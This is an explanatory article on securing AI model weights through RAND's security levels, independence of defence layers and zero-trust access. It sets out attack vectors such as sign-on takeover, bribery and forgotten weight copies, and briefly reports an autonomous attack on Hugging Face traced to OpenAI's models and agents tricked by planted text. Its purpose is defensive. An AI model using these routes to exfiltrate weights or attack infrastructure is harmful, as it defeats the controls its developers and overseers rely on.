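# Defence in depth and zero trust for protecting AI model weights

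## Model weights, the attackers and the five security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model runs its input through billions of them to produce each piece of text, and its developer stores them in one or more files on servers. Anyone who copies those files can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Weight security aims to prevent such copying. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, sorts attackers into five classes and lists the measures a lab would probably need to stop each class. The lists draw throughout on two older ideas from general computer security, defence in depth and zero trust.

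### What a thief needs

Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a rival who wanted to reproduce either model would also need the training data and the research behind it. Someone who steals the weights needs none of this. According to RAND, a thief needs only two things besides the weights file, which are hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. Running a model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words) in 2024. The architecture determines how the numbers in the file combine, and without it nobody can write the code that loads and runs the file. It is hard to keep secret because it is a small amount of information, many engineers have to know it, and an attacker might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

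*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research know-how, contrasts stolen training methods with stolen weights. A stolen method helps only someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability". Once the weights are stolen, the lab's safeguards offer little protection. Many of them are built into the weights, as the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, so whoever holds the file can remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. Account bans and usage monitoring depend on the lab running the model, so they do not work on a copy on someone else's machines. The lab also loses commercially, because a competitor could serve the stolen model at negligible marginal cost, as noted in *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on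 hiding weights in the memory of graphics chips.

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills one terabyte, and frontier models had already reached terabytes when RAND wrote its report. Files this large are easier to notice crossing a network than a design that an engineer can memorise. Their size helps the defender less against someone in the server room, because a terabyte fits on a portable drive.

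In security, exfiltration means copying data out of the systems meant to hold it. Exfiltrating weights differs from distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND includes distillation among the threats it assesses, but the weight file stays in the lab throughout, so securing the file does not prevent distillation.

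### Leaks so far

The weights of one of Meta's language models leaked online in early 2023, and in January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4. According to RAND, certainly one of these leaks, and arguably both, irreversibly released one of the most capable models of its day.

No theft of a frontier lab's weights appears to have become public since then. The widely reported break-ins of 2026 were of other kinds. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to reach OpenAI's private code as part of security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). In July the model-sharing platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that OpenAI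 traced the attack to its own models.

The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Most intruders of that calibre stay inside a system for years before anyone finds them.

### Five attackers, five levels

RAND rates attackers by operational capacity (OC), a single scale that combines skill, money, time, existing tools and access. Each security level (SL) is the protection that would probably stop an attacker with the same OC number.

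| | Attacker | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1: one person with some security training spends a few days and up to $1,000. | SL1 probably stops amateurs and untargeted attacks. |
| 2 | OC2: one capable professional with tools of his or her own spends several weeks and up to $10,000. | SL2 probably stops most professionals who are looking for an easy target. |
| 3 | OC3: ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million, or an employee abuses access that he or she already has. | SL3 probably stops criminal syndicates and insiders. |
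| 4 | OC4: a hundred specialists with a state's resources behind them spend a year and up to $10 million. | SL4 probably stops most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations. |
| 5 | OC5: a thousand specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, spend years and up to $1 billion. | SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the strongest states. |

The wording weakens from "probably" to "plausibly" for SL5, the top level, which RAND in 2024 considered out of reach for the time being. The most capable states can each run more than a hundred operations of the kind in the fourth row every year.

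The third class combines insiders with criminal groups such as ransomware gangs. An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose access an attacker has taken over. RAND groups these different threats because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, so a lab that says it meets SL2 is not claiming to be protected against them, even though they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

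Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales unchanged in July 2026. They label the weight levels WSL to distinguish them from a parallel set for research know-how.

### How RAND built the benchmarks

Each level has a benchmark, a list of the measures estimated to be the minimum for that level. The lists are based on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and on a review of the academic, commercial and official literature. RAND used these sources to compile 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. It kept a vector if there was evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that were never made public.

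The vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising credentials, such as passwords
- breaking the access control system
- bypassing that system, for instance through a forgotten copy of the data
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical intrusion
- supply chain attacks, which go through a vendor or a piece of outside software
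- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, since each can be a separate route to the file.

The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each vector against an average technology company protected at SL1. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. These are some of RAND's scores:

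| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Additional, less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A zero-day is a software flaw still unknown to the vendor, so no patch exists. A side-channel attack recovers secrets from physical traces of a computer's work, such as its electromagnetic emissions.

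RAND used the scores to set the benchmarks, placing each measure against an attack vector at the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 for that vector. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so measures against it start at SL3, while protection against side channels starts at SL4. RAND then revised the lists with the experts over several rounds to account for factors that no single score captures, including the need for redundancy. The requirement for several independent layers comes from these revisions, and the number of layers is based on the experts' judgement, not derived from the scores.

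In these scores, "success" means that the vector brought the attacker closer to the weights, which is a lower bar than stealing them. Each score also covers only one operation. If a single attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and five groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The scores are rough averages of opinion from 2024, and RAND expected them to become outdated. The Hacktron test is one sign that AI models now give small teams help they lacked in 2024, so the figures for the weaker attackers may be too low.

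RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and its experts disagreed about their contents, especially at the higher levels. A lab may miss an item but achieve the same end by other means. If it misses many, it more likely falls short of the level.

### Defence in depth and zero trust

Defence in depth means using several defences so that the target stays protected if one fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which fully prevents infection but which together reduce it considerably. The need is more pressing at SL3, where RAND assumes that an attacker has access or abilities the defenders did not expect, whether as an insider, as the owner of a zero-day, or as someone who has studied the system for longer than the people who built it. Such an attacker may be able to get past any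 single defence, so the benchmarks require two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. "Independent" means roughly that each layer should hold even if the others have failed completely.

Zero trust is a design in which no user, device or network location is trusted by default, and the system evaluates each access request separately. In older company networks, anyone who logged in from the office could reach most of what was inside, and so could an intruder who had taken over that person's laptop. Zero trust builds on two simpler practices that RAND already lists at SL1. Least privilege gives each person and program only the access that its task requires. Multifactor authentication requires at least two kinds of proof of identity, such as a password and a physical security key, so that a stolen password is not enough. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security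 Agency (CISA) publishes a maturity model for grading how far an organisation has adopted zero trust, and SL3 corresponds to "Advanced", the third of its four stages.

### What SL3 requires

SL3 adds about 40 measures to everything in SL1 and SL2, from sweeping the premises for hidden devices to hiring an elite outside team to attack the system. Three of them determine the shape of the architecture around the weights:

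- two independent security layers
- zero trust at CISA's "Advanced" stage or beyond
- restricted interfaces, so that authorised users work with the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult

The restricted interfaces are feasible because most work with a model does not involve reading the file. A program can give a customer the model's answer or a researcher the result of an experiment without handing over the weights. RAND wants that program to offer only simple forms of access and contain as little outside code as possible. The aim is to shrink the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker could try to get in. Two stronger protections appear only at SL4, though labs can adopt them sooner: hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, which shields data from the host machine while a chip processes it.

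### An imaginary lab

A hypothetical lab has one model, whose weights fill 1 terabyte. It runs the model in two data centres, one it owns and one it rents from a cloud company. Forty researchers can access the weights. A single sign-on system handles every login, from email to the servers that store the weights.

These are reasonable practices. RAND's list for SL1 includes single sign-on, which lets a small security team enforce multifactor authentication everywhere at once. Renting is also normal, and *CloakLM* describes how developers spread the work of serving users across rented chips and shared data centres, but tend to train on clusters they control more tightly.

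Suppose a criminal syndicate of the OC3 class has several months and $1 million to spend on this lab, which has only reached SL1. By RAND's scores, the syndicate has a more than 80 per cent chance of getting closer to the weights by tricking a member of staff, and a 60 to 80 per cent chance of doing so through a bribe. An attack through the services and equipment the lab buys, including the rented data centre, also scores 60 to 80 per cent. The syndicate could also steal a spare copy of the file if someone has left one on a poorly guarded server. The sign-on system is more useful to an intruder than any one researcher's password, because an intruder who controls it can log in as any of the forty, at either data centre, and pass every check that relies on that login.

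## Deciding whether two security layers are independent

Every login at the imaginary lab goes through one sign-on system, so a long list of defences there can amount to a single layer. Someone has to trace what each defence depends on to find out whether it does.

### What RAND means by "independent"

RAND's SL3 benchmark requires the security team to maintain two layers, each "believed to remain secure even if all other layers are completely undermined". Reviewers, including the outside team that attacks the system, have to test each layer separately. If either layer fails, they treat the whole system's security as having failed, even if the other layer would have stopped the attack.

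This rule exposes a layer that has stopped working when an end-to-end test would miss it. If a lab checks only whether anyone can reach the weights, it may not notice for a year that one of its two layers has failed, because the other layer stops every attempt. The rule also gets harder to satisfy as a lab adds layers. If each layer independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing its test, a lab with two layers fails the review 19 per cent of the time, rising to 34 per cent with four layers and 57 per cent with eight.

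In statistics, two layers are independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. Two weak locks, each of which half of all burglars can open, could meet that condition. RAND's definition is more demanding because each layer has to be good enough to protect the weights alone, but the security team only has to believe that it is. The team could be wrong, so anyone judging a lab's claim should ask why the team believes it.

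RAND raises the number of layers from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5 because attackers at the higher levels have more access to zero-days. At SL3 the attackers occasionally have a zero-day or a novel technique, at SL4 they have many, and at SL5 they can rapidly produce new ones. A zero-day typically works against one product, so an attacker who faces two unrelated products needs two zero-days.

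An attacker's stock of unreported flaws can be large. RAND notes that over nine years, people reported 21 high-severity flaws in OpenSSL, a leading implementation of the protocol that almost everyone on the internet uses to encrypt traffic. Many attackers find such flaws years before anyone reports them, so RAND expects capable attackers to hold several at a time. This supports using more layers against stronger attackers, but it doesn't show that the number should be exactly four or eight. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

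RAND's benchmarks include encryption, isolated networks, output limits and approval by several people, but RAND does not specify which of these count as layers or which combinations would make two. A lab could count its password check and its multifactor check as separate layers and claim to meet the requirement, while a stricter lab would count both as parts of one login.

### A procedure for counting layers

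There is no official method for checking independence, but one follows from the definition:

1. List every copy of the weights and every path by which someone could reach each copy.
2. Name the layers on each path.
3. Write down what each layer depends on.
4. Where layers on the same path share a dependency, keep one of them and strike out the rest.
5. Count the layers left on each path. The lowest count is the lab's count.

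The list of copies should include backups, checkpoints saved during training, and the copies on servers that handle customer requests. Paths include network connections, the building's doors, administrators' tools and the code that loads the weights. Labs that meet RAND's lower benchmarks already have some of this information, because SL2 requires a lab either to block unauthorised copies or to search its network for them regularly, and SL3 allows only a small number of centrally managed storage locations.

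Step three takes the most work. Six kinds of dependency cover most of what can join two layers together:

| Dependency | What to ask about each layer | How it can defeat two layers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-on | Which system confirms who the user is? | One forged login satisfies both. |
| Administrators | Who can change the settings or switch the layer off? | One stolen administrator account disables both. |
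| Keys | Where are the cryptographic keys, and who can fetch them? | One key store unlocks both. |
| Build system | What turns engineers' code into the layer's running software? | One malicious update reaches both. |
| Supplier | Whose products, code libraries and premises does it use? | One flaw, or one dishonest vendor, affects both. |
| Staff | Whose honesty does it rely on? | One person can pass both legitimately. |

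Attackers have exploited dependencies like these. RAND cites a breach at Okta, which sells sign-on services, that affected hundreds of companies. It also cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program was missing a security patch that its vendor had released more than two years earlier. A diagram of LastPass's servers would probably not have included the employee's computer.

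Two-person approval can also have a shared dependency. Suppose any change to the code that handles the weights needs two engineers to agree. An attacker who has taken over both engineers' laptops can propose a change from one and approve it from the other in the middle of the night. At SL4, RAND calls for a delay of at least 24 hours between proposal and approval, so that others have time to see the change and block it.

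Step four needs some judgement, since any two layers in the same company share something. Two layers count as independent if controlling what they share would not let an attacker through both. Layers that run on the same power supply still count separately, because cutting the power does not decrypt a file. A chief executive who can order two teams to switch off their defences is a shared dependency, even though this would not appear on a network diagram.

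### Counting the imaginary lab's layers

The imaginary lab's security team says that two layers protect the weights. A storage server checks that whoever asks for the file is one of the forty authorised researchers. The lab also encrypts the file, and a key server gives the decryption key only to those researchers. The dependencies look like this:

| Dependency | Storage check | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
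| Sign-on | Company sign-on | Company sign-on |
| Administrators | Infrastructure team | Infrastructure team |
| Keys | None | Key server |
| Build system | Company build system | Company build system |
| Supplier | Storage vendor | Key server vendor |
| Staff | The forty researchers | The forty researchers |

An intruder who takes over the sign-on system can log in as a researcher, collect the encrypted file from the storage server, and then collect the key from the key server, without ever having to break the encryption. The two layers therefore count as one. They would still count as one with separate sign-on systems, because the same administrators and the same build system control both layers.

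The lab can keep single sign-on for email and ordinary work and take the key server out of it. The key server then needs its own administrators, its own route for software updates, and its own login, with physical security keys that the security team hands out in person. The forty researchers have to carry another security key, and the lab has to pay a second group of administrators. The lab could easily undo this separation by letting researchers get a replacement for a lost security key by email, because the company sign-on controls email and would therefore control the key server again.

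With these changes, an intruder from outside faces two independent layers in the lab's own data centre. A dishonest researcher still faces none, because both the storage check and the key server are supposed to let researchers in. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so the lab needs at least two layers that hold even when an authorised person turns against it. One could be software that lets researchers run experiments without receiving the file, and another could be a limit on how much data can leave the building. Better decisions about who gets access would reduce the number of potential thieves but cannot stop someone with legitimate access.

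In the rented data centre, the cloud company may run both the storage servers and the key server. An attacker who gets control of its systems can then reach both, so the cloud company's own security is the only layer. The lab could keep the keys on its own premises, but the rented machines would still need a key whenever they load the model.

Finally, suppose an engineer once copied the unencrypted file to a test server to track down a bug and forgot about it. Anyone on the office network can read that copy. The lab's position is now as follows:

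| Path | Layers claimed | Independent layers at first | After separating the key server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder, owned data centre | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dishonest researcher | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack through the cloud company | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Forgotten copy on the test server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lab's count is the lowest figure in the last column, which is zero. Separating the key server was worth doing, but the lab cannot yet claim SL3.

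A security layer protects only the copies of the weights that sit behind it. Suppose a thief has a 1 per cent chance of getting the main copy and a 50 per cent chance of finding a second copy that the lab has forgotten. If the two attempts are unrelated, the chance of getting at least one copy is 1 − (0.99 × 0.5), or 50.5 per cent. Making the main copy perfectly safe lowers that chance only to 50 per cent, while deleting the forgotten copy lowers it to 1 per cent. RAND also warns that a thief can still take the weights from a less secure copy when the rest of the system is well protected.

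### The effect of a shared weakness

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several defences at once. Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate its effect, which they call the beta-factor model. Suppose each layer fails with probability p, and a share b of those failures come from a cause that brings down every layer together. The common cause then strikes with probability bp. Each layer also fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − b)p, and the chance that all n layers do so separately is that number multiplied by itself n times. The chance that every layer fails is therefore about

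bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

The formula is approximate because it counts twice the rare cases in which both things happen. With p = 0.1, so that each layer fails one time in ten, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two layers | Four layers | Eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 (fully independent) | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| b = 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| b = 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |
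| b = 1 (everything shared) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The imaginary lab began close to the bottom row, where more layers make no difference. With b at 0.1, going from two layers to four cuts the risk by almost half, but going from four to eight cuts it by less than 1 per cent, because the risk cannot fall below bp, which here is 0.01, however many layers the lab adds. A lab with four layers that reduces b from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts its risk about ninefold without buying another product.

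Eight layers are therefore worth having only if they share almost no dependencies, which is hard to achieve within one company because defences often have an administrator, a supplier or a build system in common. A lab that claims SL5 should be able to show the dependency table for all eight layers.

The formula is better for comparing designs than for predicting thefts because it treats failures as accidents, like a pump that breaks down on one day in ten. An attacker who finds a software flaw can use it every time until someone repairs it. Attackers also learn as they go. Someone who gets through the storage check may find documents on the server that explain how the key server works.

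The value of b is the part of the formula that fits deliberate attacks least well. For a machine, b describes how often faults happen to coincide. An attacker will look for a flaw that affects both layers, even if only one in ten does, because one break-in takes less work than two. Some of the formula's other errors overstate the risk, since it has no term for detection and an intruder who is still working on the key server may set off an alarm.

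Cost is a more natural measure for a deliberate attack. The costs of breaking independent layers add up, whereas the formula multiplies the probabilities of breaking each one. Suppose breaking the storage check costs $600,000 and breaking the key server costs another $600,000. The total is $1.2 million, more than the $1 million an OC3 group has. But if taking control of a single sign-on system costs $600,000 and opens both, the group can afford the attack.

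The same sum shows that adding layers is not enough on its own. For two layers to cost more than OC3's $1 million, each has to cost the attacker over $500,000. Four layers against OC4's $10 million need to cost over $2.5 million each, and eight against OC5's $1 billion need to cost over $125 million each. The estimate is crude because it leaves out time and the tools an attacker already owns, but each layer at SL5 has to be far stronger than a layer at SL3, so a lab cannot reach SL5 by stacking eight layers of SL3 quality.

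### When separate teams make the same mistakes

A lab can list its administrators, suppliers and keys, but two layers may also share a weakness that appears on no list, because their builders made the same mistake. Software engineers studied this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams separately write the same program from one specification. The method dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). All the versions run at once and vote on the output, so a system with three versions gives the right answer as long as two of them do.

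The full benefit depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven programmers each wrote a version of a program from the same specification, and each version then went through a million automated tests. If the versions failed independently, two that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on about one input in a million.

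The individual programs were highly reliable, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, recounts that many versions failed in exactly the same way on the same input. Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independence does not hold for this problem.

Knight and Leveson had presented early results at a conference in July 1985, and supporters of N-version programming attacked both that paper and the later one. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of the critics of misstating what they had done. Their original conclusion covered only one program and one specification, so it does not establish how often two commercial security products share a flaw. But it is enough to refute the idea that separate development guarantees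 separate failures. Several versions can still be better than one, though a University of Washington lecture slide describes the possible benefit as additive but not multiplicative.

Shared mistakes matter more in security than in the experiment. The million tests produced a joint failure only when an input happened to trigger one. An attacker can search for such an input and reuse it, so a shared flaw that would almost never cause trouble by accident can let the attacker steal a file.

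A lab cannot establish that two layers are independent by testing them together many times. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at very low failure rates. To be 95 per cent confident that the combined failure rate of eight layers is no higher than 0.00000001, testers would need about 300 million attempts without a single success. Even a rate of 0.01 for two layers would take about 300 attempts, each of which would have to resemble a real attack. The case for independence therefore has to come mainly from how the layers are built.

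### Two layers from two suppliers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has turned the idea of independent layers into purchasing rules. Its Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) programme lets government bodies protect classified data with ordinary commercial products if they use them in layers. NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook* describes designs in which data crossing an untrusted network travels inside two nested encrypted tunnels, and stored data gets two independent layers of encryption.

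This is meant to keep a single flawed product from exposing the data. According to NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) Threat Prevention*, an adversary should never be able to exploit one encryption implementation to get through both tunnels. Both layers must also authenticate the user, so that someone who gets past one still faces the other. The imaginary lab's original design lacked this protection because its key server accepted the same login as its storage server. The NSA also suggests that customers may want to hire more than one integrator (a firm that assembles and installs the system), so that no single firm has had access to every part.

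The simplest way to get independent products is to buy them from different manufacturers, and the NSA accepts this as sufficient. It now also accepts two products from one manufacturer under conditions that NSA's *CSfC Components List* sets out. The manufacturer has to document how the two products differ in four respects:

- cryptographic hardware
- main software code
- cryptographic libraries, which are packages of ready-made encryption code
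- development teams

The two layers' main code must differ significantly, and the manufacturer must show that the supply chain risk is no greater than it would be with two vendors. NSA has published approval letters for products from Samsung, Curtiss-Wright and Galleon Embedded Computing. Samsung's pair, for example, combines the encryption built into its phones with a separate program that encrypts individual files.

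These conditions are a better guide to independence than whether the products come from different manufacturers. If two manufacturers both build their products on OpenSSL, a serious flaw in OpenSSL could compromise both, yet the pair would still satisfy the NSA's rule. A lab choosing products for its own layers can ask different manufacturers the questions that the NSA asks when one manufacturer supplies both layers.

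The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI labs, has applied the practice to model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, requires at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on every link between a lab's sites. It cites the NSA's "Rule of Two", a name that does not appear in the current CSfC handbook. The requirement is meant to guard against flaws specific to one supplier's hardware, built-in software or key handling.

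For the imaginary lab, such a pair would protect the file in transit between the two data centres. It would not add to the number of layers on any other path, because a researcher or a cloud administrator accesses the data after the devices have decrypted it.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues reprints a warning from the US standards institute NIST that a more diverse system is also more complex, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations. A small team may be able to run one product well but not two. The draft also leaves open whether several encryption devices in a row can secure a long-distance link against a state. Until someone answers that question, it forbids direct network links between the zones that hold the weights, and large transfers between them must travel on encrypted physical media.

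### Zero-days in the age of AI

In 2024, RAND based its required numbers of layers on how many zero-days each class of attacker could get. AI models that search code for flaws increase the supply of zero-days, and the attackers who had the fewest may gain the most. If a criminal group can now find zero-days about as easily as a state agency could in 2024, the reason for requiring four layers at SL4 applies to that group too. A lab that only wants to stop criminals would then need four layers instead of two.

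Hacktron's use of Claude to reach OpenAI's private code fits this argument, as does the autonomous attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI traced to its own models. Neither incident shows how much cheaper zero-days have become. It is still possible to see what a given change would do. Suppose AI raises the chance of breaking any one layer from 0.1 to 0.3, while b stays at 0.1:

| Chance of breaking one layer | Two layers | Four layers | Eight layers |
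|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |
| p = 0.3 | 0.103 | 0.035 | 0.030 |

Adding a third and fourth layer helps more now that the layers are weaker, cutting the risk by about two thirds. But even with eight layers, the risk is higher than it was with two before the change. To get back to the old figure of 0.018, the lab also has to reduce what its layers share. Four layers with b at 0.03 would reduce the risk to about 0.016.

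AI may also raise b. A model that is good at finding flaws in one program is probably good at finding them in the next, so the same tool can defeat two software layers even if they come from different suppliers. This is a reason to base at least one layer on something other than software. At SL4, RAND already stops trusting software assurances at the most critical points and wants the key protections in hardware. Thiergart and colleagues likewise rely on a physical limit on outgoing data to contain a theft when other measures have failed, and an AI model cannot raise that limit by finding a flaw in the sign-on system.

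The main reply is that defenders can use the same models. A lab has the source code of its own systems, which most attackers lack, and can search it for flaws before deployment. Fixing a flaw removes it for every attacker. RAND doesn't expect a lab to have people who can discover zero-days until SL4, where it also expects a security team of about 100. AI could give a much smaller team some of that ability.

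The faster defenders can repair the flaws they find, the more they gain from finding them. At SL3, RAND gives a lab two days to install critical updates on personal devices and seven days on the systems that run its services. Many organisations have been far slower. The SamSam ransomware, active from 2015 to 2018, got into systems through flaws made public between 2010 and 2012. When the flaw is in a supplier's product, the lab also has to wait for the supplier to write the patch, and a second independent layer has to protect the weights in the meantime. If flaws become easier to find, redundancy could therefore become more important for some years, even if software eventually has fewer flaws.

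Defenders may also benefit from language models making it cheaper to write many versions of the same program. Shape of Code reports that people have begun experimenting with this. A lab could have a model write a second implementation of its access control software, which few would have paid for in the past. But in the 1986 experiment, 27 different programmers still made the same mistakes. Two programs written by the same model may have even more in common, so the model belongs in the supplier row of the dependency table for both layers.

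## Granting access to the weights under zero trust

A lab has to give some people and programs access to its weights, however many layers of defence surround them. Researchers use the weights in experiments, servers load them to process customers' requests, and engineers copy them to new data centres. Zero trust governs who gets access, what they can access and for how long.

### From trusted networks to single requests

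*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) introduced Google's replacement for older company networks, which trust whatever is inside the firewall. Google began work on it after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009, according to the web page *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. Google moved its company applications to the internet, so an employee in the office goes through the same checks as one working from home. *BeyondCorp* (2016), a later article on how Google built the system, describes an inventory that tracks the state of every known device and gateways that can turn away a device below a minimum level of trust.

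The idea itself is older. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, trace it to earlier work that includes the Jericho Forum, an industry group that in 2004 promoted the idea of limiting trust based on network location. NIST published their guide as SP 800-207. It defines zero trust as a set of concepts for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the defender assumes an attacker has already entered. An organisation that follows the guide's seven tenets does the following:

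1. It treats every data source and computing service as a resource that needs protection.
2. It secures all communication, including traffic inside its own network.
3. It grants access to one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges the task needs.
4. It bases each decision on current facts, such as the state of the device, the user's recent behaviour and any attack in progress.
5. It monitors the security of all its devices and trusts none of them by default.
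6. It checks identity and permission before allowing access, and keeps checking during the session.
7. It collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses this to improve its rules.

Rose and colleagues present the tenets as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. The imaginary lab falls far short of it, because a researcher who has logged in once can fetch the weights at any hour for any purpose. Under zero trust, logging in to email would not give a researcher access to the weights, and permission to run an experiment would end when the experiment did.

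Under one of RAND's rules for SL2, staff can work with the weights only from the internal network or through an encrypted connection into it. This is compatible with zero trust as long as staff must also meet other conditions to get access.

### One request from start to finish

A policy decision point is the component that decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision. Suppose the imaginary lab has installed both, and a researcher wants to run a two-hour experiment on the weights in the lab's own data centre. The steps below follow a design from Rose and colleagues in which each laptop runs a small connecting program and each resource sits behind a gateway.

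1. The researcher submits the job, and the program on the laptop forwards the request to the decision point.
2. The researcher touches a hardware security key, a small device that proves its owner's identity with a cryptographic signature. The signature works only for the genuine login page, so a fake page cannot capture and reuse it.
3. The decision point compares the laptop with the lab's inventory to see whether the lab owns it, whether its software is up to date and whether it has any known flaws.
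4. The decision point weighs the request against the lab's rules.
5. If the answer is yes, the decision point tells the enforcement point, here a gateway in front of the weights server, to open an encrypted session. It also issues a credential that works only for that session.
6. The checks continue while the job runs. If the laptop starts to behave oddly or the researcher asks for something new, the decision point can pause the session until the researcher touches the key again, or cut it off.
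7. The gateway closes the session when the job finishes or the two hours run out. The log shows who asked, from which device, what the decision was and what data left the server.

Rose and colleagues list five kinds of information that go into the fourth step. For this request they might look like this:

| Input | In the example |
|---|---|
| The request | One experiment on the main copy, lasting two hours |
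| People and their privileges | The researcher may run this kind of job until the project ends on Friday. |
| Devices | The laptop belongs to the lab and received its last update yesterday. |
| Requirements of the resource | A hardware key and a lab-owned device |
| Threat intelligence | No current reports of attacks on this type of laptop |

NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft guide to building such systems from commercial products, also includes the user's location and whether the request fits the user's past behaviour. A researcher who has only run short daytime jobs might ask for eight hours at three in the morning. Even if the researcher's privileges and laptop were in order, the lab might want a person to look at the request first.

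Where the gateway sits matters as much as the decision to grant access. Rose and colleagues compare a badly placed gateway to an airport security checkpoint, since everyone who passes it can wander around the departure area. If the lab's only gateway guards the entrance to the data centre's network, an intruder who gets past it can try every server inside. A gateway directly in front of the weights server would leave an intruder much less to explore.

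### Requests from software and AI agents

A server that handles customer requests has to load the weights when it starts. Nobody is there to touch a security key, so the server can identify itself with a digital certificate that the lab has issued to that one machine. Instead of checking a laptop, the decision point checks that the server is running the approved software. The permission covers only loading the weights into memory. The session may last for weeks, so the lab can make the certificate expire every few hours and repeat the checks at each renewal. The gateway closes the session when the server shuts down or fails a check. Customers never reach the weights, so they don't need this permission.

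Zero trust is harder to apply to AI agents. If a researcher asks an agent to run experiments overnight, the easiest method is to let it use the researcher's login, but then the agent can do everything the researcher can, and the log does not show which of them did what. It is safer to give the agent its own identity, record whom it is working for, and grant it only the part of the researcher's access that the task needs. That access should expire in the morning. If the agent needs anything more, the researcher has to approve it with the hardware key.

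In 2020, Rose and colleagues wrote that it was an open issue how software agents should prove their identity. They were discussing agents that help to administer a network, but two of the risks they describe also apply to agents with access to model weights. An agent may face a weaker check than a person, such as a single stored password where a person would need two kinds of proof. An attacker may also trick the agent into doing something the attacker has no permission to do. Agents built on language models are particularly exposed to such tricks because they can mistake text in a web page or a downloaded file for instructions. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is another reason to keep an agent's access narrow, even if nobody has tampered with the agent.

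An agent should not count as one of the people who approve a sensitive change. If an agent writes the change and the researcher running the agent approves it, only one person has looked at it. Having one agent review another's work adds little if the same person controls both.

### How many people should have access

RAND's rules for staff become stricter with each level. SL1 allows a code from a text message or an app as the second proof of identity. SL2 requires hardware security keys for all "sensitive interactions", which include direct access to the weights, work on any code that can access them, and changes to settings that affect their security. Staff must use the key for each interaction, or again after a short period such as 60 seconds. The system records each interaction in a log that nobody can edit. SL2 still allows the whole relevant development team to have access.

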